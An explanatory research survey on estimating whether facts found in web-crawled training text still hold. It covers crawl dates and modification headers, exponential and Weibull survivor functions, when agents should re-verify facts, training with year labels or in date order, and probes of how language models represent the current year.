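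These figures depend on the Last-Modified header. The researchers concede that it is sometimes wrong but say many of these cases can be detected. Thompson's results suggest that the header could mislead them when a server gives the time of the crawler's visit as the modification date, because a part that had not changed for years would then count as proof of a mismatch. This matters less for ordinary image files, which are more likely to have real modification dates.

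Many mismatches are harmless, such as a newer logo on an old page, and the researchers leave open how to tell which ones matter. Training text usually comes from a page's main file, which the crawler fetches all at once, so old articles do not normally end up with new sentences this way unless the page loads its text from separate files. Arquivo.pt, a web archive, advises site owners against frames, an older technique that shows several pages as one, because it is hard to give the result a single correct publication date. The problem is wider for models that also learn from images. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) found that old versions of wiki pages could appear with the current versions of their images, so an article from 2010 might come with a map from 2014.

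### What a crawl date tells about training text

For most pages in a training set, the crawl date is the only date that is always available. Like the first archived copy in the 2021 example, it shows that the text was written no later than that date, but not how much earlier.

It is still unclear how far crawl dates lag behind writing dates across a whole crawl, but Thompson's sample gives a partial answer. About one in nine of its pages from the September 2023 crawl that had a Last-Modified header were dated before 2023. The share with text from before 2023 is probably much larger, because a server that rebuilds a page on every visit gives it a new date, however old the article is.

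The lag between writing and crawling does no harm if a developer only wants to keep later text out of a model, as Yan and colleagues did, but it matters when the crawl date is used as the date of writing. Klein, Balakireva and Van de Sompel accepted the archive's time stamp as an archived page's date if it fell within the period they were studying. They knew this could let in pages from before the event, but they also checked the content of each page and judged the time saved to be worth the risk.

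Using the crawl date as a document's date makes old facts look new in a training set. Suppose that on 19 January 2025 the crawler copied both the article about Petra Novak and a 2015 profile that names Lars Holm as chief executive of Aldine Freight. A program that relies on the crawl date would treat these conflicting pages as equally recent, although the article was ten months old and the profile almost ten years old.

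With the correct writing dates, the program could identify the article about Novak as the newer one, but it would still not have the valid time of either fact. A present-tense sentence shows at best that its writer believed the fact on the day of writing, not when the fact became true or when it will stop being true.

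## How the chance that a fact still holds falls with time

Even if a source doesn't show when a fact will stop being true, a reader can estimate the chance that it still holds.

Researchers in automated planning worked on this problem in the 1980s, because a robot that plans ahead has to assume that most of what it has seen will stay the same. In *The Logic of Persistence*, Kautz (1986) gives the example of someone at work who infers that their car is in the parking lot because they left it there that morning. Most planning programs assumed by default that a statement stays true until something makes it false. In *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, Dean and Kanazawa (1989) object that such a program can stop treating a statement as true only if it can predict the event that makes it false. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure that it won't be there on the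 next ride, but can't say who will take it or when.

Dean and Kanazawa replaced the default rule with a *survivor function* for each kind of fact. The function gives the probability that a fact of that kind still holds a given length of time after it became true. An agent is still following the default rule if it sends Petra Novak a contract in September 2026 because of an article from March 2024.

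### A constant rate of change

The simplest survivor function assumes that a fact is equally likely to change in every short period, however long it has already lasted. That chance per unit of time is the change rate, λ. To find the chance that a fact survives for a time τ after its last check, divide τ into *n* short steps. The fact changes in any one step with a probability of about λτ/*n*, so it survives all of them with a probability of about (1 − λτ/*n*)^*n*. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

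P(still holds after τ) = e^(−λτ)

The average time until a change is 1/λ. If people hold a post for four years on average, λ is 0.25 a year, and a postholder's name that was right 18 months ago has about a 69% chance (e^(−0.375)) of still being right. If a shop price lasts ten days on average, λ is 0.1 a day, and the price has a 90% chance of still being right after one day, 50% after a week and 5% after a month.

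In this model, the estimate depends only on the rate and the time since the last check, so misdating the evidence makes the estimate wrong. For Aldine Freight, the chance that Novak still heads the firm on the day the agent sends the contract is 53% if we count from the article's publication, 66% if we count from the crawl date, and almost 100% if we count from another agent's message a few seconds earlier.

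Dean and Kanazawa's program estimated the rate from durations it had observed, while later experiments test whether models can predict a fact's duration from its wording. Dean and Kanazawa simulated a warehouse where a robot loaded trucks and drivers left if they had to wait too long. Over 300 simulated days, a robot that estimated the drivers' patience as it worked loaded 79.2% of the trucks. A robot with the true figures loaded 79.6%, and one that served trucks in order of arrival loaded 68.1%. The robot that estimated patience was given each truck's class and the general shape of the survivor function in advance.

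### The freshness and age of copied pages

A search engine has to keep millions of copied pages current with a limited number of visits. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, defines two measures of how current the copies are. The *freshness* of a copy is 1 while it matches the live page and 0 once the page has changed. For a whole collection, freshness is the share of copies that match. The *age* of a copy is 0 while it matches the live page; once the page changes, age is the time since that change. If a crawler copied a page a year ago and the page changed yesterday, the copy's age is one day.

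Expected freshness is 1 just after a visit and e^(−λ*t*) a time *t* later. If the crawler returns at a fixed interval *I*, the average over the interval is

average freshness = (1/*I*) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λ*t*) d*t* = (1 − e^(−λ*I*)) / (λ*I*)

A crawler that visits a page as often as the page changes on average (λ*I* = 1) therefore has a correct copy only 63% of the time. Changes come at random moments, so several may fall between two visits and none between the next two. To keep the copy correct 80% of the time, the crawler must visit about twice as often as the page changes.

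Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that a crawler always keeps its copies correct for more of the time by visiting every page equally often than by visiting each page in proportion to its change rate. In their example, one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the crawler can make only one visit. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is an even chance that the day's change has already happened and the new copy will stay correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. For the fast page, the expected gain is only 1/36 of a day, because the next change soon makes the new copy wrong.

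When five visits a day are shared among five pages that change between one and five times a day, the schedule with the highest freshness never visits the page that changes most often. The schedule with the lowest average age visits the faster-changing pages slightly more often than the others.

Giving up on fast-changing pages makes sense for a search engine that wants as much of its index as possible to be correct. An agent about to act on a price can't ignore that price just because it changes quickly, but it can check that one price right before acting.

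### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a check always reveals the current value. An agent should then check a fact before using it if

(1 − e^(−λτ)) × loss from an error > cost of a check

If *c* is the cost of a check divided by the loss, the check is due once τ exceeds −ln(1 − *c*)/λ. When a check costs 5% of the loss, −ln(0.95) is 0.0513, so the four-year post is due after 0.205 years, or about 75 days. For small values of *c* the wait is close to *c*/λ, which means that doubling either the change rate or the loss roughly halves it. Some invented averages show how widely the results vary:

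| Average time until a change | Chance of surviving 18 months | Check due, at 5% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days (a shop price) | Practically zero | After 12 hours |
| 6 months (a software version) | 5% | After 9 days |
| 4 years (a post) | 69% | After 75 days |
| 40 years (a company's name) | 96% | After 2 years |

In practice a check can be wrong, and an agent can often decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes both possibilities for an agent that can act, abstain for a fixed penalty, or first run a check that carries its own penalty. A check that is sometimes wrong can become worthless when the stakes are high.

 

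Suppose an agent can check the name that has a 31% chance of being stale after 18 months, and the check is right 90% of the time. If the check confirms the name, there is still about a 5% chance that the name is stale. Once the loss from a mistaken action is more than about 21 times the loss from abstaining, the agent should abstain even after a confirmation, so it gains nothing from running the check. Under the simple rule, the agent would instead check more readily as the loss from a mistaken action grew.

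*ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) treats a check as a step the agent could have used for its task. The value of a check is the smaller of two amounts: the chance that the item is stale times the loss from using it, and the chance that it still holds times the benefit lost by leaving it unused. This value is therefore low when the agent is nearly certain whether the item still holds. The program runs a check only when its value per step exceeds a running threshold, which rises when the budget for checks is tight.

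They tested this in a simulated world where paths closed and prices moved without notice. The agent, the small open model Qwen3-8B, started with a briefing of 26 correct items. Without checks, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on an item that was still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on an item that had changed. The program raised overall success from 51.1% to 71.9% while using at most 12 of every 100 steps for checks. An agent with the same limit that did not weigh the value of each check reached 61.9%. With no limit, that agent spent 70.7% of its steps on checks and still did worse than the limited program.

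### Between the decision and the action

A fact checked just before a decision may no longer hold when the action happens. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that chooses a suitable restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces a power cut that will close the restaurant by dinner time.

Their theory gives each decision six timestamps: when somebody wrote the evidence, when somebody last verified it, when the model decides, the last moment to revise the decision, when the user acts, and when the outcome becomes known. The age of the evidence at the time of action is the gap between verification and decision plus the gap between decision and action. With a constant change rate, the chance that the fact still holds when the user acts is

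e^(−λ × gap before deciding) × e^(−λ × gap before acting)

Perfectly fresh evidence raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't change the second, so the chance that the fact still holds at the time of the action can't exceed the second factor. For the four-year post and an action three months after the decision, that limit is 94%. If a decision depends on several facts that change independently, their rates of change add up, and with ten such posts the limit falls to 54%.

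Splitting the exponential formula into two factors shows where each remedy can help. Better retrieval before the decision affects only the first factor. To reduce the risk from the second, the agent has to decide later or receive news after it has decided.

Merimi and colleagues then divide accuracy into the delivery of later news and the model's judgement of it:

*A* = (1 − π)*K* + π[ρ*S* + (1 − ρ)*L*]

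Here π is the share of decisions that should change, and *K* is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand. For a decision that should change, ρ is the chance that the decisive news reaches the model, *S* is the chance that the model switches if the news arrives, and *L* is the chance that it switches without the news. Suppose half of the decisions should change, and the model keeps 90% of the decisions that should stand. Suppose also that it always switches a decision that should change if the decisive news arrives, and never does otherwise. Its accuracy is then 75% if 60% of the news arrives and 95% if all of it does.

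The tests used three sets of invented decisions, 313 in all, each with two options and a stream of invented news. With perfect evidence at the start and no later news, accuracy was 45.5%, 36.0% and 50.0%, exactly the share of decisions in each set that should stay unchanged. The design guarantees this match, because a decision that receives no news keeps its original choice without a call to the model, though Merimi and colleagues count it as confirmation of the ceiling. The result also doesn't test the exponential formula, because the program that generated the news determined how often decisions should change.

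In the set of 128 decisions, a decisive notice might name the restaurant, its district, a local nickname for the district, or the substation that supplies it. Keyword search over the text of the decision delivered 62% of these notices, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then made the right choice in 78.9% of decisions. Searching all the stored background facts as well delivered every decisive notice and raised the share of right choices to 93.0%, but it also delivered 89 of 96 notices that only looked relevant.

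Alternatively, a model wrote "watch conditions" at the time of the decision, describing events that would spoil the plan. Searching with these conditions retrieved 92% of the decisive notices and only 20 of the misleading ones. Claude did about as well as with the full background (91.4%), while the weaker Ministral 8B improved from 54.7% to 61.7%.

All three models switched in at least 90% of cases once a decisive notice arrived. They differed much more in how they handled news that should have changed nothing. The table gives the share of sound decisions that each model kept when it received only news related to its choice, with 16 decisions behind each figure:

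| News about the chosen option | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that ends before the planned activity | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A change that begins after the activity | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| Harmless news | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| Trouble at a facility the user doesn't need | 25% | 63% | 100% |

Each notice included the date its change would take effect, and the prompt told the models to ignore changes that fell outside the time of the activity. But Ministral and Qwen3-235B mostly reacted to the announcement without comparing the dates. In another set of 75 decisions, a simple filter that dropped notices about changes starting too late raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, though with so few decisions this could be chance.

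Dean and Kanazawa had proposed a planner that records the reasons for a commitment and reconsiders it when its expected value falls below a threshold, which can happen just because time has passed. Merimi and colleagues' system reconsiders a decision only when news arrives, so it keeps the decision indefinitely if the relevant notice never reaches it. A system could use both triggers.

### Where a constant rate fails

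Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption of a constant rate of change on about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites, which they crawled every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the exponential curve. They acknowledge that daily visits are too infrequent to measure very fast changes, that four months is too short to measure slow ones, and that pages with a regular update schedule may not fit the curve. The test also didn't measure whether the facts on a page had changed, only whether the page had.

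Elections and contract ends break the assumption of a constant change rate most clearly. Take an office with a fixed four-year term and no early departures. If the holder's name is checked at a random moment, the chance that the same term is still running 18 months later is 62.5%, not far from the exponential model's 69%. But the chance that the name is still right depends heavily on when in the term the check happens. A name checked just after an election is certain to be right for the next 18 months, while one checked a year before the term ends will be right 18 months later only if the holder wins again. Checking every 75 days would find nothing new during the term and could still detect the handover more than two months late. A system that knows the end date should schedule a check for that day and use a low change rate for unexpected departures before it.

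Dean and Kanazawa saw a similar problem with their truck drivers, who would almost certainly wait for a while and then leave at around the same time. The exponential curve falls fastest at the start, so a planner that relied on it could load the latest arrival first and lose the driver who had waited longest. Dean and Kanazawa added an initial delay during which the probability stays at 1, and suggested a straight-line decline as an alternative to the curve.

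Other facts become less likely to change as they get older. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve, e^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*), to facts from 107 Wikipedia articles and 1,163 simulated patient records. The rate at which facts change is constant if *k* is 1, falls with age if *k* is smaller, and rises with age if *k* is larger. With *k* = 0.5 and *T* = 4 years, a new fact has a 61% chance of surviving its first year, while a 16-year-old fact has a 94% chance of surviving another year. A constant rate of 0.25 a year would give both facts a 78% chance.

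Karhade found *k* below 1 for every group of facts except chemotherapy drugs (*k* = 1.48), which doctors give in courses of fixed length. These results are weak evidence about how individual facts age, because the Wikipedia data count many rewordings as changes and the patient records reflect the rules of the simulator that produced them. A mixture of stable and unstable facts also produces a falling rate even if each fact has a constant one, as with the collection of short-lived and long-lived web pages. Still, a reader who can't tell the stable facts from the unstable ones has good reason to put more trust in those that have already held for longer.

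Using the wrong rate can make an agent fail more often. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an agent that checked items on a schedule based on published half-lives succeeded 68.3% of the time while the world roughly matched those half-lives, and 46.7% once it no longer did. Search systems that lower a document's score as it ages have the same problem. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) found that the best rate of decay differed between types of fact.

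The basic formula also assumes that a fact never returns to its old value. Suppose a road closes every ten days on average and reopens after five. If it was open a month ago, the formula gives only a 5% chance that it has stayed open throughout, but the chance that it is open now is about 67%. Wu and colleagues handle this with a second rate, μ, for changes back. The chance that the old value holds after a time τ is then

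μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] e^(−(λ + μ)τ)

If a fact can become true again after it stops being true, the chance that it holds settles at μ/(λ + μ) instead of falling to zero, where λ is the rate at which it stops being true and μ is the rate at which it becomes true again. In one experiment, a program's success rate dropped by five points when it was made to treat every change as permanent. Allowing for this matters less for a post like Novak's, since former chief executives rarely return to the job.

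Facts can also change together, as when a takeover replaces a firm's whole management. The 54% ceiling for ten posts holds only if they change independently. If only a takeover could replace any of the ten managers, and the chance of one in those three months is 6%, the chance that all ten names are still right is 94%. Checking one name then also gives evidence about the others. An agent that finds a new chief executive on the firm's website should also doubt the finance director's name, even if it checked that name last week.

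## Training experiments with dated and time-ordered text

A language model needs a fact's age to estimate whether the fact still holds, but ordinary training loses most of that information. Several research groups have therefore changed how they train models. Some add dates to the text or present it in date order, while others train separate models on text from different periods or adjust a trained model to answer as of a chosen year.

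These changes can serve different aims. An up-to-date model answers "Daniel Osei" when a user asks who heads Aldine Freight without giving a year. A model that can answer for any year gives "Lars Holm" for 2012 and "Petra Novak" for 2025. A model that links each fact to its year can supply the date itself, for example by adding that its information about Novak dates from 2024.

### A year in front of every text

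In 2021, Dhingra and colleagues cut news articles into sentences and put the year of publication in front of each one, as in "year: 2014". They then hid names and dates in the sentences and trained T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, to restore them. The training text came from a million articles for each year from 2010 to 2018.

Without dates, the model in the earlier example gave Holm a higher probability than Novak because Holm's name appeared more often. If every sentence carries its year, the model can learn a separate probability for each year, and the larger number of sentences naming Holm no longer lowers Novak's probability.

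To test this, they built TempLAMA, a set of questions drawn from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata. They took facts with a start or end date after 2010, looked for subjects whose answer had changed, and kept the nine relations with the most such subjects, including employer, sports team and head coach. They wrote one sentence template per relation, filled it with up to 1,000 common subjects, and made a separate question for each year in which an answer was valid. For example, the answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The set has 50,310 questions covering 11 years. They used a few in training to teach the models the format, but no subject appeared in both training and test.

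The table compares the model trained with year labels ("Temporal"), one trained on the same text without them ("Uniform"), and nine models, one for each year ("Yearly"). The F1 scores measure, from 0 to 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. None of these models was trained on news from 2019–20.

| Model | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | Gaps in news, 2010–18 | Gaps in news, 2019–20 |
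|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| Yearly | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| Temporal | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

The labels raised scores on TempLAMA by only 1.5 points for the years in the training text. Even this gain is hard to interpret, because the Uniform model got no year as input and so had to give the same answer for every year. For example, it named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, where the Temporal model named David Cameron. Some of the gain may come from having the year in the question rather than in the training text. Labels made no real difference to the smallest model and added about two points to the score of the largest, which had 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

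Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that a publication year is only a rough guide to when a statement was true. But only about 4% of their news sentences mention a year from the training period, so even a rough label gives most sentences a date they would otherwise lack.

For 2019–20, no model predicted a fact that had changed after 2018. The Temporal model scored higher because it was better at answering questions about facts that had stayed the same. Dhingra and colleagues then took questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018 and asked them again with later years, up to 2029. The Temporal model lost confidence in its old answer faster when the fact had changed between 2010 and 2020 than when it had not, as if it had learned roughly how often such facts change.

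They also wrote 86 questions about future locations. A model should be more certain about where the Space Needle will be in a given year than about where the NBA All-Star Game will be, and the Temporal model was. Its uncertainty about things that rarely or never move stayed nearly flat until 2022. After that, its uncertainty rose even for landmarks, though it shouldn't have.

The labels made the clearest difference when the models were updated with new text. Dhingra and colleagues trained both models further on mixtures of 2019 news and older news. The Uniform model learned about 2019 but got worse on 2010–18 with every mixture. The Temporal model lost very little as long as new text made up no more than 60% of the mixture. With labels, a new name for 2019 doesn't have to replace the name that was right for 2015. When the mixture was half new text and half old, 10,000 extra training steps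 brought the Temporal model level with a labelled model that had trained on all the years for 300,000 steps.

### Web crawls in date order

Fabre and colleagues left the text unlabelled and changed only its order. They trained two 6-billion-parameter models, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web crawls. One model received the crawls shuffled together, and the other in date order, at about 315 billion tokens per year. After each year of data, they put the ordered model through a cool-down phase, in which the training steps get steadily smaller, and saved a copy.

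Their test, KairosQA, also comes from Wikidata. They started from 17 million dated facts and kept relations whose answer had changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025. They then kept only the 20% of subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, because a wrong answer about an obscure subject may only mean that the subject was missing from the model's training data. After checks by a language model and by hand, 7,167 pairs of subject and relation remained, such as the Charlotte Hornets and their head coach. Roughly three quarters of the pairs are about sports teams, coaches and awards.

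Every question names a year, and most of the wrong options are answers that were right in neighbouring years. In the main version, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. In another version, the model writes its own answer.

On general tests of language and knowledge, the ordered model trailed the shuffled model for the first half of training and then caught up. On KairosQA, the shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and scored near chance on questions about 2024. The final ordered model scored 38.6% for 2024, well above chance.

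The comparison is confounded because the ordered run covers crawls from 2018 to 2025, while the shuffled run covers only those from 2020 to 2024. Fabre and colleagues had trained the shuffled model before this project began. They argue that the 2018 and 2019 crawls gave the ordered model no unfair advantage because the text in those crawls is of lower quality. This argument does not apply to the 2025 crawls, which also contain a good deal about 2024.

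The saved yearly copies are better evidence that order matters. Each copy did best on the year just before its training text ended, including the copies that had not yet reached 2025. The shuffled model showed no such peak, although it was trained on crawls up to 2024. It was probably trained on more of them, too, since 2.5 trillion tokens spread evenly over five years is 500 billion per year.

Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled models peak on older years because web crawls repeat older facts. A page from 2020 that stays online can appear in all five years of crawls, while a page from 2024 can appear only in the last. Even if a fifth of pages vanished every year, a page from 2020 would appear in an average of 3.4 of the five yearly crawls. People also keep writing about past seasons and former office-holders. Shuffled training gives all these repetitions equal weight. Old pages also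 recur in ordered training, but the last changes to the model's weights come from the newest text. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for instance by removing the repeats.

The model trained on time-ordered text lost some older knowledge as it gained recent knowledge. It scored 32.4% for 2020, about six points lower than for 2024. The loss was smaller when the model wrote its own answers, probably because later copies of the model had trained on more text.

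Two attempts to recover the older knowledge failed. Fabre and colleagues averaged the weights of the yearly copies in four different ways, and every average did worse than the final model for every year from 2018 to 2025. They also used filtered 2020 text for half of the training data in the final cool-down phase. This slightly improved the multiple-choice scores for older years but lowered those for 2021 to 2025.

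### Updating a model month by month

Developers who keep a model current face the same conflict between new and old knowledge each time they add a web crawl. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated this process with 114 crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first crawl, then updated it on one crawl at a time, without access to later ones. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart.

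The model updated only on new text predicted recent pages well but became much worse at older ones. The best remedy was replay, which mixes older text into each update. Giving every month so far an equal share worked poorly over such a long period, because by the end the newest crawl made up less than 1% of each update. An even split between new and old text worked better. Combining this split with training steps that shrank over the years roughly matched the series of retrained models on general web text and used 2.6 times less computation.

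The right amount of replay depended on how fast a subject changed. Replay helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995. It hurt with the documentation of PyTorch, a library from 2016, and with questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, where older text is more often out of date. A single replay ratio for the whole web is therefore a compromise between facts that change at different rates.

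Li and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average training penalty. A lower value means the model predicts the text better. They also tried scoring answers for accuracy, but the results were too noisy. A model can predict 2024 web pages better because it has learned their style and vocabulary, so lower perplexity doesn't prove that it names the right office-holder. Li and colleagues gave the model no dates, but they suggest timestamps for later work.

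In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) further trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages crawled after each model's cutoff. They then scored the models' answers to questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff, and five improved on events before it. The average gains were 0.043 and 0.027 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1.

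They attribute the second gain to repetition in the crawls. Only 30–40% of the web addresses were new, so the update replayed old material without any deliberate mixing. But the models avoided forgetting only on balance. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, the model that gained most, OLMo2-7B, changed 25% of its answers from wrong to right and 13% from right to wrong. Some of these changes must be due to guessing. A curated set of 6 billion tokens did about as well as a broader one of 40 billion. Both are tiny compared with the 315 billion tokens per year that Fabre and colleagues used, and this smaller size may be one reason older knowledge suffered less.

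### One expert for each period

A system can avoid overwriting old knowledge by never training the same weights on two periods. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six small "expert" models, each on web text from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about 2018, the system switches off the experts trained on later periods. The remaining three each assign probabilities to the next token, and the system takes a weighted average.

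This design keeps later information out of an answer, but doesn't ensure that the answer is right for the year in question. The experts for 2013–14 and 2015–16 also contribute to an answer about 2018 and may make an outdated name more likely. Faro and colleagues also sorted their text by crawl date, so each expert's training text includes older pages.

The system answered about 10,000 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were labeled past, future or irrelevant. Its best versions scored about three points higher than general models with 3 billion parameters, although each of its experts had only 480 million. The paper is unclear about which errors the system avoided. The abstract reports up to 15% fewer wrong answers labeled future, but the discussion says the system mainly reduced past and irrelevant ones.

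Splitting the training text among experts also lowered general ability. The best versions averaged 49.6% on eight standard tests, while a single model trained on all the text averaged 52.5%. Each expert learns grammar and lasting facts from only a fraction of the data.

### Turning a finished model towards a year

A model may give an outdated answer even when it has learned the current one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's responses best matched the answers for 2019, though its training text runs to September 2022. The largest version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when any answer from 2000 to 2023 counted as correct.

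They then fine-tuned this model by training it briefly on 5,000 questions with the answers for 2022, leaving the year out of the text. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose questions for which the model had come closest to the right answer in ten attempts.

| Method | F1 for 2022 answers | F1 if any year's answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt that names 2022 and gives five dated examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
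| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the latest answer the model knows | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by more than 10 points and left the other score almost unchanged. It mostly changed which known answers the model preferred and taught it few new ones. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training examples, so the model had to apply this preference to new subjects. Fine-tuning on examples with answers from random years did not have the same effect. Fine-tuning towards 2010 raised the score for that year to as much as 2.8 times its original value.

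For 2022, a prompt that named the year did almost as well as fine-tuning, without any training. The advantage of fine-tuning is that users can leave the year out of their questions. But a model fine-tuned to answer for 2022 will go out of date, and the method can't bring out facts that the model never learned.

### When a timestamp in the text helps

Year labels do little for a model that trains on text in date order. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied labels and order with invented biographies of 25,000 people, covering 2000 to 2024. Each person has six attributes, some of which never change, while the employer changes about ten times. They put the same records into six training sets, either shuffled or in date order, with year labels on all, half or none of the records.

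They calculated how much the year helps to predict a value within a stretch of training text:

value of the year = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, V is the value (such as the employer's name), I is the person and attribute, and Y is the year. If half the records in a stretch name Holm and half name Novak, the uncertainty is one bit without the year and zero with it, so the year removes one bit. If every record comes from 2012, they all name Holm and the year removes nothing. In the invented biographies, the year removed at most 0.01 bits when the records were in date order and 0.69 bits after shuffling.

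When every record included a year, the model trained on shuffled text answered well for all periods. The model trained in date order answered well for the period it had just read but quickly forgot earlier ones, despite the years in the text. A model learns to use dates when conflicting versions of a fact appear close together in training.

Zhao and Zhu also counted the training steps needed to replace one fact, stopping when the new value became more probable than the old one. The table gives the median for their smallest and largest models:

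| Parameters | Year on every record? | Date order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | No | 51 | 88 |
| 110 million | Yes | 53 | 73 |
| 682 million | No | 49 | 118 |
| 682 million | Yes | 54 | 87.5 |

Training on text in date order makes a fact much easier to replace, mainly because the first correction to the weights is larger, not because the model starts closer to the new answer. Including years in the text also speeds up updates for models trained on shuffled text, which fits the finding of Dhingra and colleagues, but slightly slows updates for models trained in date order.

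Zhao and Zhu then combined the two arrangements by shuffling the older records and presenting the recent ones in date order. Only this arrangement did well both on past years and on current facts when the question gave no year. It also needed 16–44% fewer update steps than full shuffling.

The biographies are much cleaner than a web crawl, because a record labelled 2010 always states what was true in 2010. The combination therefore still needs a test on real pages with reliable writing dates. *MAPLE* (2026) uses news text, which is closer to real conditions, but studies place instead of time. Training with information about where each text came from gave a modest, consistent benefit over supplying it only with the question. Most of the benefit probably came from the web address. The paper also proposes using the method with publication dates but does not test this. Since many news addresses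 contain the date, keeping the address might already preserve some of that information.

### What the experiments measured

| Experiment | Current answer to a question without a year | Right answer for a given year | Model supplies the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhingra and colleagues: year labels | Not measured | Measured | Partly measured |
| Fabre and colleagues: date order | Tried, but scores too low to compare | Measured | Not measured |
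| Li and colleagues: monthly updates | Not measured, only the prediction of text from each period | Not measured | Not measured |
| Öncel and colleagues: updates after the cutoff | Partly, through news questions | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| Faro and colleagues: one expert per period | Not measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Zhao and colleagues: fine-tuning | Measured | Measured, through prompts that name the year | Model gives a year, but nobody scored it |
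| Zhao and Zhu: order and timestamps | Measured, mostly on invented people | Measured on invented people | Not measured |

The result for date order covers only questions that name the year, as all those in KairosQA do. It doesn't show how the ordered model would answer a user who just asks, "Who coaches the Hornets?" Fabre and colleagues also tried the questions from *Set the Clock* without a year, but all the models scored between 1.5 and 10, too low for a useful comparison.

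Hardly any studies measured whether a model can supply the date of a fact. Dhingra and colleagues fine-tuned their models on questions whose answers are either names or dates. The main model with year labels got 5.1% of answers exactly right and the one without them got 4.7%, but these figures combine names and dates.

Zhao and colleagues came closest with the version in the last row of their results. For each training question, they worked backwards from 2022 to find the latest year whose answer the model seemed to know. They then trained the model to name that year before answering. The scores measure only the answers, not how often the year was right.

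## Where models hold time internally

Training experiments show how dates affect a model's answers, but not what happens inside the model as it answers. Researchers can study this in models with downloadable weights. A model's internal activity consists of activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in a prompt.

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. It is a small, separate classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. If it does well, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Checking whether it does requires a causal intervention, which changes the activations while the model is running, for example by setting some to zero or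 replacing them with those from another prompt. If the model's answer then changes as expected, the model was using the altered activations.

### A signal that a fact has changed

Elbadry and colleagues asked six models who held various posts in years after the models' cutoffs, and trained probes to detect whether the holder had changed since the cutoff. Given one fact that had changed and one that had not, the probes ranked the two correctly 83% to 95% of the time. Methods that rely on the model's confidence, or on signs that its answer is correct, averaged 49% to 57%. The models gave about 31% of their stale answers with more confidence than a typical correct answer.

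Changes after the cutoff are missing from the training text, so the probes must rely on other cues, such as the kind of post or the year in the question. The researchers tested only questions about years after the cutoff, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting a late year. They also gave identical questions to pairs of models, choosing posts that had changed hands between the two cutoffs. The probe for the older model gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. They conclude that the probes detect each model's own state of knowledge. But a question about 2023 falls after Llama-2's cutoff and before Qwen-2.5's, so the probes may partly detect that the year is beyond the model's training text.

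The researchers then removed a related direction, which is a weighted combination of activation values, from the models' activations. None of 300 Llama-2 answers changed, and fewer than 9% changed in each of three other models. The models therefore seem to make little use of this signal. The test isn't conclusive, because the direction came from the average difference between stale and correct answers about heads of government, not from the probe, so some of the information the probe uses may have remained. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) similarly cautions that its own probe, which predicts whether a model would give a current or an outdated answer unaided, doesn't show that the model recognises which answer is current.

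### Two versions of the current year

Whether a fact has expired also depends on the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) present two ways to measure what year a model treats as current.

One measure uses grammar to find a model's implied year. After the words "In 1960 there", a model normally continues with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to continue with "is", "are" or "will". The researchers tested every year in a range and defined the implied year as the earliest one for which the present and future forms together were more probable than the past forms. The stated year is the model's average answer to ten prompts that directly ask for the current year.

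In 13 models without instruction training, the implied year differed from the training text's cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An earlier method of estimating cutoffs from text was off by 2.71 years. Four of the 13 implied years were exact, eight were one or two years too early, and one was a year too late.

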